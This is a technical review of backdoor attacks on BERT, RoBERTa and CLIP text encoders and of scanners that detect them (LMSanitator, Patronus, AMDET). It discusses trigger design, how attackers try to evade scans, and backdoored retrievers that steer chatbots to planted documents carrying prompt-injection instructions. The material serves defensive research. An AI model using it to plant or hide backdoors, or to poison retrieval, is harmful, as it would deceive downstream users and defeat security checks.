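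Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, measured what a preset-output backdoor does to BERT's embeddings.

| Average cosine similarity between | Clean BERT | Backdoored BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Different texts, no trigger | 0.638 | 0.688 |
| Different texts, same trigger | 0.652 | 0.991 |
| A text and its triggered version | 0.971 | 0.084 |

The second row shows the same collapse that DECREE exploits in image encoders. The last row shows that a planted trigger also moves a text's embedding by about 85 degrees, while an ordinary word barely moves it. LMSanitator searches for both effects together.

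### The search

The defender needs the model's weights and some clean, unlabelled sentences. Wei and colleagues used 2,000 from Wikipedia articles. The search runs as follows:

1. Make a copy of the suspect model and freeze the weights of both versions.
2. Take a batch of 32 sentences. Feed them unchanged to the copy.
3. Feed the same sentences to the suspect model, but insert seven free vectors among each sentence's token vectors, at a randomly chosen position.
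4. Compare the two sets of outputs, and adjust the free vectors by gradient descent to lower a loss.

Seven vectors leave room for a trigger of up to three words, since most words take one to three tokens. The loss has two main parts. Write F(x) for the output with the soft trigger and F₀(x) for the output of the untouched copy. The distance loss is

L_D = −average over x of MSE(F(x), F₀(x))

where MSE is the squared difference between two vectors, averaged over their 768 numbers (1,024 in the large models). Minimising L_D pushes the outputs away from where they belong.

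The diversity loss makes the outputs in a batch alike. For each of the 768 output positions, the scanner takes the 32 values from the 32 sentences, turns them into probabilities (presumably with a softmax) and computes their Shannon entropy, −Σ p ln p. Entropy is highest when all the values are equal. With four sentences, the values 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 give probabilities of 0.25 each and an entropy of ln 4 = 1.39, while the values 2, 0, 0 and 0 give an entropy of only 0.92. The loss is the negative of the entropy, so the search favours soft triggers that give every sentence the same output.

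This is a collapse objective for text, like DECREE's loss for images. LMSanitator's soft trigger always has seven vectors, so the method can't judge by trigger size as DECREE does with patch size. It relies instead on how far the outputs move, how closely they agree and how easily the search produces the collapse.

The attacker's output vector is hard to find because the loss is flat almost everywhere. When Wei and colleagues planted a single target embedding in RoBERTa-large, early versions of the search found it about once in 20 attempts. LMSanitator therefore restarts the search many times, each time starting from the vectors of different real tokens. It also uses a large step size at first to cross the flat regions, then cuts it to a hundredth once a gradient grows large, which suggests that a backdoor is near. Without this cut, searches on RoBERTa-base almost never succeeded.

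Repeated searches tend to rediscover the same vector, so a third loss, the path loss, pushes the output away from vectors c₁, c₂, … that earlier searches have found:

L_P = −maxᵢ MSE(F(x), cᵢ)

The formula may contain a mistake, because the maximum picks out the farthest known vector, and the nearest would be the natural one to avoid. A search that landed exactly on c₁ would still score well if c₂ were distant. Even so, the path loss helped in practice. On one BERT-base model, the search found three different vectors within 53 restarts with the path loss, but only two after 1,000 restarts without it.

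### Two filters and a verdict

A soft trigger can disturb a clean model too, so LMSanitator uses two checks to discard suspicious triggers. One drops any soft trigger containing a number outside the range of values in the model's token table, because extreme inputs can produce extreme outputs in any model. The check applies to each number separately, so a vector can pass it and still be unlike every real token.

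The other filter addresses a pattern that Wei and colleagues saw in clean models, where the soft trigger moved the outputs far away but left them as varied as before. It keeps a candidate only if its diversity loss is below about −3.446. With 32 sentences the lowest possible value is −ln 32 = −3.466, so the outputs must agree almost perfectly. LMSanitator classifies the model as backdoored if any candidate survives both filters after 30 restarts, and as clean otherwise.

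### The detection test

Wei and colleagues ran 960 trials, half on clean models and half on backdoored ones. They used base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and four attacks: NeuBA, POR, BToP and a variant of POR that plants the vector at every token. Each backdoored model had six triggers of one or two random words. LMSanitator correctly identified whether the model was backdoored in 92.8% of trials.

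| Model | Clean models flagged (of 120) | Backdoored models missed (of 120) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 8 | 27 | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 13 | 0 | 94.6% |
| BERT-large | 8 | 8 | 93.3% |
| BERT-base | 0 | 5 | 97.9% |
| All | 29 of 480 | 40 of 480 | 92.8% |

The scanner caught 91.7% of the backdoored models and raised false alarms on 6.0% of the clean ones. RoBERTa-large accounted for 27 of the 40 misses. If each restart had a one-in-20 chance of finding a planted vector, 30 restarts would miss it with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. In a separate test with only one planted vector per model, the scanner missed 20% to 23% of the RoBERTa-large models. The one-in-20 figure was measured before the search was improved, so the match may be partly luck, but too few successful searches seems a good explanation for the misses. Wei and colleagues recommend more restarts for large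 models and fewer for small ones, though more restarts also give a clean model more chances to produce a false alarm.

Wei and colleagues set the scanner's thresholds by planting BToP backdoors in five extra models of each architecture and adjusting the settings until the scan worked on them. The required distance ended up five times as large for RoBERTa-base as for RoBERTa-large. In the test, the scanner missed 1 of 120 models backdoored with BToP and 2 of 120 with POR, but 18 with NeuBA and 19 with the every-token variant. The tuning may have favoured BToP, although the scanner did almost as well on POR, which was not used for tuning. A defender with a new architecture would have to repeat the tuning. That takes little compute, since poisoning a RoBERTa-large took under 70 minutes on one graphics card, but it prepares the scanner only for attacks that the defender thinks to imitate.

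Two choices in the test make it easier than scanning an unknown download. Wei and colleagues kept only backdoored models in which the planting had fully succeeded. They also fine-tuned all the clean models from four downloads, one per architecture, so the 6.0% may not hold for unrelated clean models. Xu and colleagues found that short strings left over from web pages, such as "Email Cancel Send", could shift the output of an untouched RoBERTa-large enough to disrupt classifiers built on it. They didn't test whether such strings also make the outputs alike, which would have to happen for LMSanitator to raise a false alarm.

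The defender must also choose which output to examine: the classification token for NeuBA and POR, the blank for BToP, or the ordinary tokens for the every-token variant. On clean RoBERTa-base models, scans of these outputs had false positive rates of 15%, 10% and 3%, respectively. A cautious defender would run all three scans. If their errors were independent, about 26% of clean models would fail at least one. The real figure is probably lower, since a model that fails one scan may be more likely to fail another, but it can't be below 15%.

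### Finding all the planted vectors

A defender who wants to keep using a backdoored model needs to find every target embedding. Wei and colleagues ran 1,000 restarts on each of 42 backdoored models from 12 architectures and found 239 of the 252 planted embeddings, or 94.8%. They would still have found 228 if they had stopped after 200 restarts in a row without a new one.

The search also found vectors that the attacker had not deliberately planted. One matched the output of a text containing two triggers, "qt" and "pt", and looked like a blend of their target embeddings. These extra vectors don't make the verdict wrong, because the model is backdoored, but they make the number of vectors found a poor guide to the number of triggers.

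The same search worked on two backdoored models that the NeuBA team had published on Hugging Face, with six triggers each. It found all six vectors in the RoBERTa model and five of six in the BERT model. This is the closest thing to a field test, but the models were known to be backdoored, and the search used the settings for finding vectors rather than those for deciding whether a model is backdoored. The BERT model's backdoors were fairly weak after Shen, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned it. A trigger placed once at the start of a text succeeded 31.0% of the time on average. The symbol "≡" succeeded 98.7% of the time, and none of the other five succeeded more than 30% of the time. A scan of the downloaded model can therefore find target vectors whose triggers would mostly fail after fine-tuning.

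The defender can use the recovered vectors to screen incoming texts. LMSanitator compares the signs of each new output's numbers with those of every recovered vector. If more than 80% match (at least 615 of 768), it treats the text as triggered. It then removes words one position at a time, and longer stretches if necessary, until the match disappears. In 72 combinations of task, attack and model, the attack success rate fell below 1% in 40 and below 5% in 50. But Wei and colleagues added any planted vectors that the search had missed before running this test, so the results show how the screening works after a perfect search.

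### The trial against PICCOLO

To compare LMSanitator with PICCOLO's search over real words, Wei and colleagues planted six POR backdoors in each of 12 models. PICCOLO needs a classifier, so they trained one on each model to sort news into four topics. PICCOLO searched five times for each topic and LMSanitator restarted 20 times, so each method made 20 attempts per model.

| Result over 12 models | PICCOLO | LMSanitator |
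|---|---|---|
| Searches that converged | 8 of 240 | 93 of 240 |
| Models with at least one converged search | 5 | 12 |
| Models where it found something planted | 0 | 12 |
| Planted items found | 0 of 72 triggers | 33 of 72 vectors |

When PICCOLO did converge, it found words that fooled the classifier without being triggers. LMSanitator found at least one planted vector in every model, though only one of six in RoBERTa-large. On the two XLNet models, all 20 searches converged but found only two of the planted vectors.

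Wei and colleagues explain the gap by plotting how the loss changes around the correct answer. For an ordinary backdoor tied to a label, PICCOLO's loss has a wide basin around the true trigger, so a search that starts nearby can reach it. For POR, the basin is small and surrounded by steep peaks, while LMSanitator's basin is larger. PICCOLO also adds layers in front of the model to represent whole words, which lengthens the gradient's path.

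The explanation is plausible, but the comparison favored LMSanitator, which only had to recover the attacker's output vector, while PICCOLO had to find a trigger word. Wei and colleagues also left out PICCOLO's second check, because it expects the backdoor to involve the classifier. If the triggers were the two-letter tokens planted in their main tests, PICCOLO's list of common words may not have contained them, just as it lacked "mb" in the Penn State trial. Wei and colleagues didn't run DBS, arguing that its way of escaping poor solutions can't help a search that never gets near a good one. The trial shows that PICCOLO is unsuited to these backdoors, but not that every search for real words would fail.

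### A later trial that searches for real words

Zhao and colleagues' method, Patronus, finds the trigger words themselves. It searches for several triggers at once, swapping tokens as Wallace and colleagues did, but its loss uses no labels. The loss is contrastive, like SimCLR's, and treats the clean texts as one group and the texts carrying each candidate trigger as a separate group. For triggers of several tokens, Patronus chooses from a list of 7,000 words.

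Patronus accepts a candidate only if the cosine similarity between a text and its triggered version is below 0.4 and the similarity between different triggered texts is above 0.9. Patronus detected 435 of 436 backdoored models and flagged none of 15 clean ones. Fifteen clean models are too few to estimate a false positive rate of a few percent.

Zhao and colleagues also reran LMSanitator on 15 language models, using 100 restarts instead of the 1,000 that Wei and colleagues had used. The table gives the share of planted triggers each method found, as a range across three versions of the attacks.

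| Method | Single-token triggers | Word triggers | Hours for each set of 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSanitator, 100 restarts | 90–93% | 61–76% | 20–104 |
| Patronus, most thorough setting | 99–100% | 77–86% | 12–32 |

A rival team's results for LMSanitator on single tokens are close to the original 94.8%, which is reassuring. Its weaker results on whole words show that the original test, which used two-letter triggers, was relatively easy. More restarts would probably have improved both results but taken longer. LMSanitator is slow only when it searches for every trigger. Wei and colleagues found that deciding whether a model is backdoored takes it about 7 minutes for BERT-base and 16 for RoBERTa-large, while PICCOLO takes 6 on a BERT-base model. *LT-Defense* does not search for triggers, and instead uses a small set of clean examples to look for a skew that poisoned training leaves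 in the model.

Zhao and colleagues object that fine-tuning changes a model's outputs, so target embeddings recovered beforehand no longer match. This is a fair criticism of LMSanitator's screening step when users fine-tune the model. It matters less for detection, since the defender can scan the model before changing it. It also matters less under prompt-tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged.

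The rerun covered the same generation of models as the original, including BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa and XLNet. Zhao and colleagues also tested one text-generating model, GPT-Neo, where they used their two similarity cut-offs to separate triggers from ordinary words with 95.3% accuracy. But that experiment tested Patronus, so it gives little evidence of how LMSanitator would perform on newer encoders.

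### Attackers who try to hide

Wei and colleagues also built backdoors designed to escape their scanner. Strong enough evasion worked but mostly ruined the attack. The attack remained partly useful in a narrow range of weaker evasion. In one such setting, the scanner caught only half of the models, and the triggers still changed 78% of predictions but produced the intended label just 38% of the time. That low rate would matter less to an attacker who only wants the system to fail than to one who wants a particular answer.

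### Sentence embedders remain untested

None of these trials includes a sentence embedder. Such a model typically averages the vectors of all tokens and scales the result to length 1, whereas LMSanitator reads the raw vector of a particular token. Averaging doesn't stop the attack. Shen, Ji and colleagues planted two triggers in BERT's averaged output, and after fine-tuning on product reviews, an average of 1.29 insertions of one trigger, or 1.00 of the other, changed the label. LMSanitator's every-token test comes closest to this case, because if every token's vector matches the target embedding, their average does too.

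Scaling the output vectors to length 1 breaks LMSanitator's thresholds. The squared differences between two such vectors sum to at most 4, so their MSE over 768 dimensions is at most 4/768, or about 0.005. LMSanitator records a find only when the MSE is at least 0.1, so it would report every such encoder as clean. If the scanner uses a softmax, its diversity filter would let everything through, because the 32 values at each position are so small and close together that their entropy is almost at its maximum for any batch of sentences.

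Cosine cut-offs like those of Patronus don't depend on scale, but they rely on the attacker's vector being far from those of ordinary text, as vectors made of 1s and −1s are. An attacker could instead choose the embedding of a real sentence, as the BadCSE attack does, according to *UOR* (2023). In Zhao and colleagues' clean BERT, the average similarity between different texts was 0.64. A trigger that moved every text's embedding to that of an ordinary sentence would therefore leave it with a similarity of around 0.64 to the original. That is above the cut-off of 0.4, so Patronus would reject the true trigger. Encoders trained for sentence similarity usually spread unrelated texts further apart, so the same cut-off might work better for them.

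## AMDET: scanning CLIP text encoders and the false alarms of clean models

CLIP's text encoder turns each prompt into a single vector for comparison with images, so it is closer to a sentence embedder than plain BERT is. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion also use it to encode users' prompts. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a backdoored encoder that returns the embedding of "cat" whenever a prompt contains the trigger "V". An image generator built on this encoder would draw cats, and an image search would return them, whatever else the prompt asks for.

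Their scanner, AMDET, looks for such backdoors without labels or knowledge of the trigger, the target or the training data. It needs the encoder's weights, a few thousand prompts and a clean reference model from the same family.

The attacks in their study apply BadEncoder's recipe to the text encoder. One version uses the embedding of another text as the target, and the other uses the embedding of an image.

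### Tokens that become alike within one prompt

CLIP's text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, adds a start token and an end token, and fills any remaining places with padding. It returns a vector for every token, and the end token's vector supplies the embedding of the whole prompt. For a prompt with N token vectors x₁ to x_N, Wang and colleagues measure how alike they are:

Sim = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)

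They computed this for 375 prompts with a trigger and 375 without, on CLIP, LongCLIP (which accepts longer texts) and SigLIP (a relative of CLIP with a different training loss). Triggered prompts scored around 0.8 on all three models, clearly higher than clean ones. Part of that 0.8 may come from padding tokens that resemble one another, since padding fills most of the positions in a short prompt. But clean prompts contain padding too and still score lower.

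DECREE's loss has a similar formula but measures collapse across many images, while the measure above captures similarity among the tokens of a single prompt, which Wang and colleagues call assimilation. An encoder could show either effect without the other. For example, a trigger could make every token of "a man with glasses" point north and every token of "a red bus" point east. The tokens within each prompt would then match, but the two prompts' embeddings would be at right angles. Or a trigger could move only the end token's vector to the target, so that the prompts' embeddings collapse together while their other tokens stay distinct.

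Token assimilation can also produce collapse in CLIP. The text encoder reads from left to right, so each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the trigger comes directly after the start token, its output vector is therefore the same in every prompt. If all the other tokens have a similarity of at least 0.95 to that vector, any two triggered prompts have a similarity of at least 2 × 0.95² − 1, or about 0.8.

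### Attention moves to the trigger

In each layer of the encoder, a token collects information from other tokens as a weighted average, and the weights are called attention. Wang and colleagues found that tokens in a clean prompt give most of their attention to the start token. When a backdoored encoder processes "zzzz a man with glasses", where "zzzz" is the trigger, most of the attention goes to "zzzz".

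An example shows why this makes the tokens alike. Suppose the trigger contributes the vector (1, 0), and two other tokens collect (0, 1) and (0, −1) from the rest of the prompt. If each token puts half of its attention on the trigger, the results are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which have a cosine similarity of 0. If each puts 90% on the trigger, the results are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), and the cosine similarity rises to 0.98.

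By the same arithmetic, the tokens of a clean prompt should become alike because they all attend to the start token. Wang and colleagues offer a proof that they do so less than the tokens of a prompt containing the trigger, but it depends almost entirely on two plausible assumptions. The first is that the start token contributes a vector much smaller than those of the other tokens, while the trigger contributes one of similar size to theirs. The second is that attention concentrates more on the trigger than it does on the start token in a clean prompt. The measurements are better evidence, because attention to the trigger and the similarity between tokens rose almost in step while the backdoor was being trained.

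Other work has found related effects. *Apple of Sodom* (2022) compared a backdoored sentence embedder with its clean counterpart on the text "I love the cf music", where "cf" is the trigger. The clean model's classification token never attended to "cf", while the backdoored model's attended to it strongly in the last four layers. *T2IShield* (2024), an earlier paper by the AMDET team, described triggers in image generators that "assimilate" other tokens in the attention maps connecting words to parts of the picture.

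Chew et al. (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, found an exception in backdoors made with Textual Inversion, a technique that learns a new token vector for a chosen concept. When they used "beautiful car" as the trigger and the dog breed "chow chow" as the target, the trigger did not take over the attention maps. It probably acts like an ordinary word with a changed meaning, so it works without suppressing the rest of the prompt. They examined the image generator, not the token vectors inside the text encoder, but a scan that relies on assimilation could well miss such a trigger.

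### The search

AMDET inserts one free vector v, a soft trigger, directly after the start token of each prompt and adjusts it by gradient descent. In the main tests the shadow dataset was 4,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts for image generators. Write P for a prompt, P̂ for the same prompt with v inserted, f for the suspect encoder and f_ref for the clean reference model. The search minimises a sum of three losses:

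- Assimilation loss = −Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(f(P̂)ᵢ, f(P̂)ⱼ), which makes the token vectors within the prompt alike.
- Deviation loss = cos(f(P), f(P̂)), which moves the prompt's output away from its original value.
- Anchor loss = cos(f(P̂), f_ref(P̂)), which looks for a v that the suspect and the reference model treat differently.

The paper gives the weights of the last two losses as 0.1 in one place and 1 in another. As printed, the assimilation loss also sums N² similarities, which is thousands for a full-length prompt, while each of the other two losses contributes only one. The other two would then hardly matter, yet removing either changes the results a great deal, so the code presumably averages the similarities.

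LMSanitator's diversity loss compares different prompts, but none of AMDET's three losses does. AMDET instead depends on assimilation to bring the prompts together. LMSanitator also needs no trusted model, because it compares the suspect only with a copy of the same model, whereas AMDET's reference is a separate encoder that reads the text with v in it.

During the search, AMDET tries v on a set of test prompts. It declares the encoder backdoored as soon as v meets three conditions:

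1. For at least 99% of the prompts, the average similarity between token vectors is above 0.8.
2. For at least 95% of the prompts, the outputs with and without v have a cosine similarity below 0.
3. At least 80% of the curvature values of the loss around v are positive.

AMDET declares the encoder clean if the search makes two passes through the shadow dataset without meeting the detection conditions. With batches of ten prompts, two passes make about 800 updates, and the published algorithm checks the conditions inside the loop. A clean encoder therefore has many chances to cause a false alarm, though these chances are not independent because successive versions of v are similar.

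### Clean encoders that behave as if backdoored

The third condition is needed because a clean encoder can meet the first two. Wang and colleagues ran their search on OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder and found a vector with the same effect as a planted trigger. When they loaded the vector into Stable Diffusion, the generator produced nearly the same picture regardless of the rest of the prompt. This is a natural backdoor, a small input change that makes a clean model's outputs nearly identical although nobody planted it.

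Researchers had already found the same problem in classifiers. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the image sent 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to a single class. A planted trigger shown for comparison covers 4.6%, so a scanner that judges by size alone would rate the clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. Text models have natural backdoors too, and in one normally trained sentiment classifier, the single word "tomatoes" flipped the predictions for 90% of the test examples.

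Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the make-up of the training data, and argue that they are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit either. That is true of a patch or a word, but a vector such as the one in OpenAI's encoder is harder to exploit because nobody can type it into a prompt. An attacker could still use it where a system lets people load their own token vectors, as Stable Diffusion does.

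Natural backdoors cause false alarms in scanners. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, report that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round of the TrojAI contest had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. The number of clean models flagged depends on the largest trigger the scanner allows. When the limit rose to 3,200 pixels, the ABS scanner could flag more than 400 of the 552. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, conclude that natural backdoors make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear.

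*EX-RAY* separates natural backdoors from planted ones in classifiers by comparing internal features. In one clean model, a small patch makes the model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, and the patch contains the eyes and beak of a junco. *EX-RAY* finds the features that distinguish hummingbirds from juncos and the features that the patch activates. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the backdoor as natural. This removed 78–100% of the false alarms from ABS, but up to 30% more of the planted backdoors were missed. The comparison needs labelled examples of both classes, so it doesn't work on an encoder.

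### Judging a backdoor by the shape of the loss

AMDET looks instead at how the loss changes around v. It picks two perpendicular directions, δ and η, one of which points downhill, and computes the loss at points v + αδ + βη. At each point, it uses the loss at neighbouring points to estimate a 2-by-2 matrix of second derivatives. The matrix's two eigenvalues are the curvatures in the two main directions at that point. A positive eigenvalue means the loss curves upwards in that direction, and a negative one means it curves downwards.

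AMDET computes the share of curvature values that are positive over all the points. A bowl such as x² + y² has two positive curvatures everywhere, so its share is 1. A saddle such as x² − y² has one positive and one negative, so its share is 0.5. The scanner treats a share of 0.8 or more as the sign of a backdoor.

Wang and colleagues justify this with the standard approximation for a small step Δ away from v:

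L(v + Δ) ≈ L(v) + ∇L(v)·Δ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ

where H is the full matrix of second derivatives. They reason that the attacker's training explicitly optimised the backdoor, so v sits at a minimum. There the slope ∇L(v) is close to zero and H curves upwards in every direction, which leaves a smooth bowl. Nobody optimised the corresponding region in a clean encoder. The vector found there need not be a minimum, so a slope remains and the surface is lopsided.

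The argument has a gap because the attacker adjusts the encoder's weights, while the defender adjusts v. The defender finds v by the same descent on the same loss in both kinds of encoder, so a search that runs long enough should reach a local minimum in either. The loss could still be smoother around a planted backdoor because the attacker trains the trigger to work inside many different prompts, which probably makes the encoder's response to it less sensitive to small disturbances. The approximation is also reliable only close to v, while AMDET's setting for the spread (σ = 5) places its points at a typical distance of about 6. Whether that is close depends on the length of v.

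One experiment on CLIP tested the filter at different thresholds. The last column below is an estimate that assumes the experiment used equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders, as the main trial did.

| Required share of positive curvatures | Precision | Recall | Clean encoders flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 63.43% | 100% | 58% |
| 0.70 | 68.96% | 100% | 45% |
| 0.80 | 75.65% | 97.33% | 31% |
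| 0.90 | 78.41% | 90.11% | 25% |

The paper's text says that a smaller threshold raises precision and lowers recall, which is the reverse of what its table shows. The table must be right, because a laxer filter flags every encoder that a stricter one flags, so its recall can't be lower. The filter removes false alarms, but no threshold cleanly separates backdoored encoders from clean ones. At 0.90, the scanner already misses a tenth of the backdoored encoders and flags perhaps a quarter of the clean ones.

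### The test on 3,600 encoders

The main trial used 1,800 backdoored encoders, 20 for each combination of three base models, two kinds of target and trigger lengths from 1 to 15 tokens. Wang and colleagues also made 1,800 clean encoders by fine-tuning the same base models on captions from COCO, a public set of everyday photographs.

AMDET's average F1 score was 89.90%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only when both are high. Each row of the table covers 300 backdoored encoders and, if the clean ones were divided evenly, 300 clean ones. The false positive rates are calculated from the other figures using that assumption.

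| Encoder | Target | Precision | Recall | False positive rate (derived) | Similarity of recovered output to the real trigger's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Text | 87.30% | 91.67% | 13% | 0.86 |
| CLIP | Image | 87.74% | 90.67% | 13% | 0.88 |
| LongCLIP | Text | 88.29% | 98.00% | 13% | 0.83 |
| LongCLIP | Image | 87.88% | 94.65% | 13% | 0.83 |
| SigLIP | Text | 100% | 79.67% | 0% | 0.51 |
| SigLIP | Image | 100% | 78.66% | 0% | 0.49 |

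For CLIP with a text target, the figures work out at 275 of 300 backdoored encoders caught and 40 of 300 clean ones flagged. The other three CLIP and LongCLIP rows work out at 38 or 39 false alarms each. These similar counts suggest that the clean encoders are very much alike, as expected, since each is one of three base models fine-tuned on the same captions. The 1,800 clean encoders are therefore closer to three independent test cases. The zero for SigLIP may be due more to that one base model than to the scanner. A defender can't infer much from any of these rates about an encoder fine-tuned heavily on, say, medical reports, because heavier fine-tuning moves an encoder further from its reference model, which is one of the things the search rewards.

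On SigLIP, AMDET instead raised no false alarms but missed about one backdoored encoder in five, and the output it recovered was on average about 60 degrees from the real trigger's. Wang and colleagues suspect that SigLIP's training loss spreads its embeddings out more, making the target harder to find. If so, it is surprising that AMDET could still tell most backdoored encoders from clean ones. Perhaps planting a backdoor leaves other weak points in the encoder besides the trigger, and the search finds those.

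On CLIP and LongCLIP, the recovered vector reproduces the target well enough to show a defender what the attacker wanted. When the team loaded the vectors into Stable Diffusion, the pictures showed the same subject as those from the real trigger.

The second stopping condition limits which targets AMDET can find. A similarity of 0.86 is an angle of about 31 degrees. If the recovered output lies 31 degrees from the target and more than 90 degrees from the original prompt, the target must be at least 59 degrees from the prompt. An attacker could try to evade the scan by choosing a target closer than that to ordinary prompts, but such a target would change the encoder's behaviour less.

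A scan took about five and a half minutes on average on one consumer graphics card. Recall on CLIP stayed above 90% for every trigger length, which makes sense because a single free vector only has to reproduce the trigger's effect, not its words. Recall also stayed above 92% when the prompts came from COCO or ChatGPT instead of DiffusionDB. When the same encoder contained between one and five triggers, recall was around 80%. This is a little surprising, since more triggers should give the search more to find. The search may drift between several targets without settling on any.

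AMDET appears to raise more false alarms on CLIP in the experiments on individual settings than in the main trial. With the default settings, precision is 75.65% and recall 97.33%, compared with roughly 87% and 91% in the main trial. By the same estimate as before, the false positive rate rises from 13% to 31%. Both experiments used 4,000 prompts and the same three thresholds. Their different loss weights might account for the gap, but the paper does not explain it. A defender scanning a CLIP encoder with AMDET would not know which false positive rate to expect.

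### The search needs a trusted reference

Wang and colleagues also removed each loss in turn, again on CLIP.

| Losses in the search | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 75.65% | 97.33% |
| Without the deviation loss | 55.76% | 100% |
| Without the assimilation loss | 65.43% | 48.57% |
| Without the anchor loss (no reference model) | 50.00% | 0% |

Without the reference model, AMDET caught no backdoored encoders, so the 50% precision reported for this test can't be right. Natural backdoors are a likely explanation for the failure. OpenAI's clean encoder already has a vector that makes tokens alike and moves the output far away, and an encoder fine-tuned from it probably inherits something similar. A search without a reference may keep finding the inherited vector, which the curvature filter then rejects, and the encoder passes as clean. With the reference, that vector scores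 badly because both models respond to it in the same way, so the search has to look for a vector that affects only the suspect this way.

Without the deviation loss, precision drops by 20 points, which by the same estimate means AMDET flags about 79% of the clean encoders. The loss therefore matters more than Wang and colleagues suggest when they call it auxiliary.

A reference is easy to get when the suspect encoder is a fine-tuned copy of a well-known model, because the defender can download the original from its maker. An encoder trained from scratch may have no such original. The reference also has to be free of the same backdoor. If an attacker publishes a backdoored encoder and somebody else fine-tunes it, a defender might scan the new version with the attacker's original as the reference. Both encoders would then respond to the trigger in the same way, and the anchor loss would steer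 the search away from it.

### An attacker who suppresses assimilation

To test whether AMDET can be evaded, the team assumed an attacker who knows that it relies on token assimilation and penalises assimilation while planting the backdoor. They trained 75 encoders at each of three penalty strengths, one of which was zero.

The penalty barely affected detection. Recall was 97.45% without it, 96.00% at the middle strength and 97.14% at the highest, while the attack success rate fell from 100% to 97.50%. One reason may be that the attacker penalises the real trigger, whereas AMDET can find any nearby vector that still makes the tokens alike.

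This is limited evidence of robustness, because the attack still worked almost every time at the highest strength tested, and an attacker could have gone higher. DECREE raised its penalty until the attack failed, which showed how much evading detection weakens the attack. The AMDET test stops well before that point, and recall alone doesn't show whether the penalty reduced assimilation at all. An attacker could also target the curvature filter by training the encoder so that the loss around the trigger is as uneven as in a clean model, which the reported test doesn't cover.

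### Backdoors that sit elsewhere in CLIP

Scanning the text encoder misses backdoors hidden elsewhere. *CLIP-Inspector* covers the case where a customer pays an outside provider to adapt CLIP to a list of classes. The provider hides the backdoor in the learned prompt, a set of vectors that the text encoder reads together with each class name. Both encoders are left untouched, so neither AMDET nor DECREE would have a backdoor to find in them.

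Poisoned captions may not put a backdoor in the text encoder either. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) rebuilt five published attacks on CLIP. For four of them, they paired a clean model's image encoder with a backdoored model's text encoder, and vice versa. BadEncoder succeeded 99.98% of the time with the backdoored image encoder and 9.88% with only the backdoored text encoder, which is chance level for ten classes. ToxicTextCLIP, which poisons the captions in the training data, never succeeded more than 0.13% of the time, even with both encoders backdoored. A usable backdoor in the text encoder seems to require an attacker who trains that encoder directly, the kind of attacker AMDET assumes.

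Xiang and colleagues then built such an attack, BadTextTower. A query with the trigger behaved like the attacker's chosen query 99.1% of the time, and the target ranked first in every search. Tasks that use only CLIP's image encoder were almost unaffected. BadTextTower would be a good test for AMDET because a different team designed it.

AMDET does not seem to have been independently tested or published in a journal since Wang and colleagues posted their paper on 29 November 2025. Their laboratory, VIPL (2025), announced in December 2025 that the journal T-PAMI had accepted a paper by the same four researchers, but that paper describes a different method, which detects backdoors in image generators.

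## Trigger inversion tried on dense retrievers

A dense retriever is a sentence embedder that a search system uses to match queries with passages. Many chatbots retrieve passages this way before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, so whoever controls the retriever influences which passages the chatbot receives.

A backdoored retriever ranks passages normally until a query contains the trigger. The trigger shifts the query's embedding so that the system returns the wrong passages. A small shift may not be enough, because the attacker's passage has to outrank other passages in a collection that may hold millions. If a system returns three passages and the best three score 0.82, 0.80 and 0.79, the attacker's passage must score above 0.79 to be returned.

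### What activates the backdoor

Some retriever backdoors react to a word or phrase. *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses rare tokens such as "cf" when attackers type the trigger themselves, and ordinary phrases such as "Can you tell me?" when unsuspecting users are meant to set it off. The retriever then fetches passages written to support a false answer. For example, a triggered "who" question might always retrieve passages naming the same person.

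The trigger can also be a topic. Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, poisoned the data on which a victim fine-tunes a retriever. Afterwards, queries about Alzheimer's disease fetched a planted document with instructions for the chatbot, such as to recommend a link. Another version used nutrition as the topic, where queries need not share a word as the Alzheimer's queries do. The planted document ranked first for 99–100% of the Alzheimer's queries and 97–98% of the nutrition queries. On other queries, the retriever's precision stayed within 0.01 of that of a retriever fine-tuned on clean data.

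Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) used grammatical mistakes as the trigger in *Whispers in Grammars*. They put mistakes of 27 types, copied from student essays, into some of the training queries and their correct passages, so the retriever learned to match mistakes with mistakes. They then added 10,000 passages containing mistakes to a collection of 21 million. At least one of these passages reached the top five for 8.8% to 52.2% of queries with mistakes, depending on the question set, and for at most 1.5% of queries without mistakes.

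A backdoor in a code search engine can depend on both the query and the code. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a common query word such as "file" retrieves code that contains a particular identifier, for example a variable name. The attacker's vulnerable code reached the top five results 51.29% of the time.

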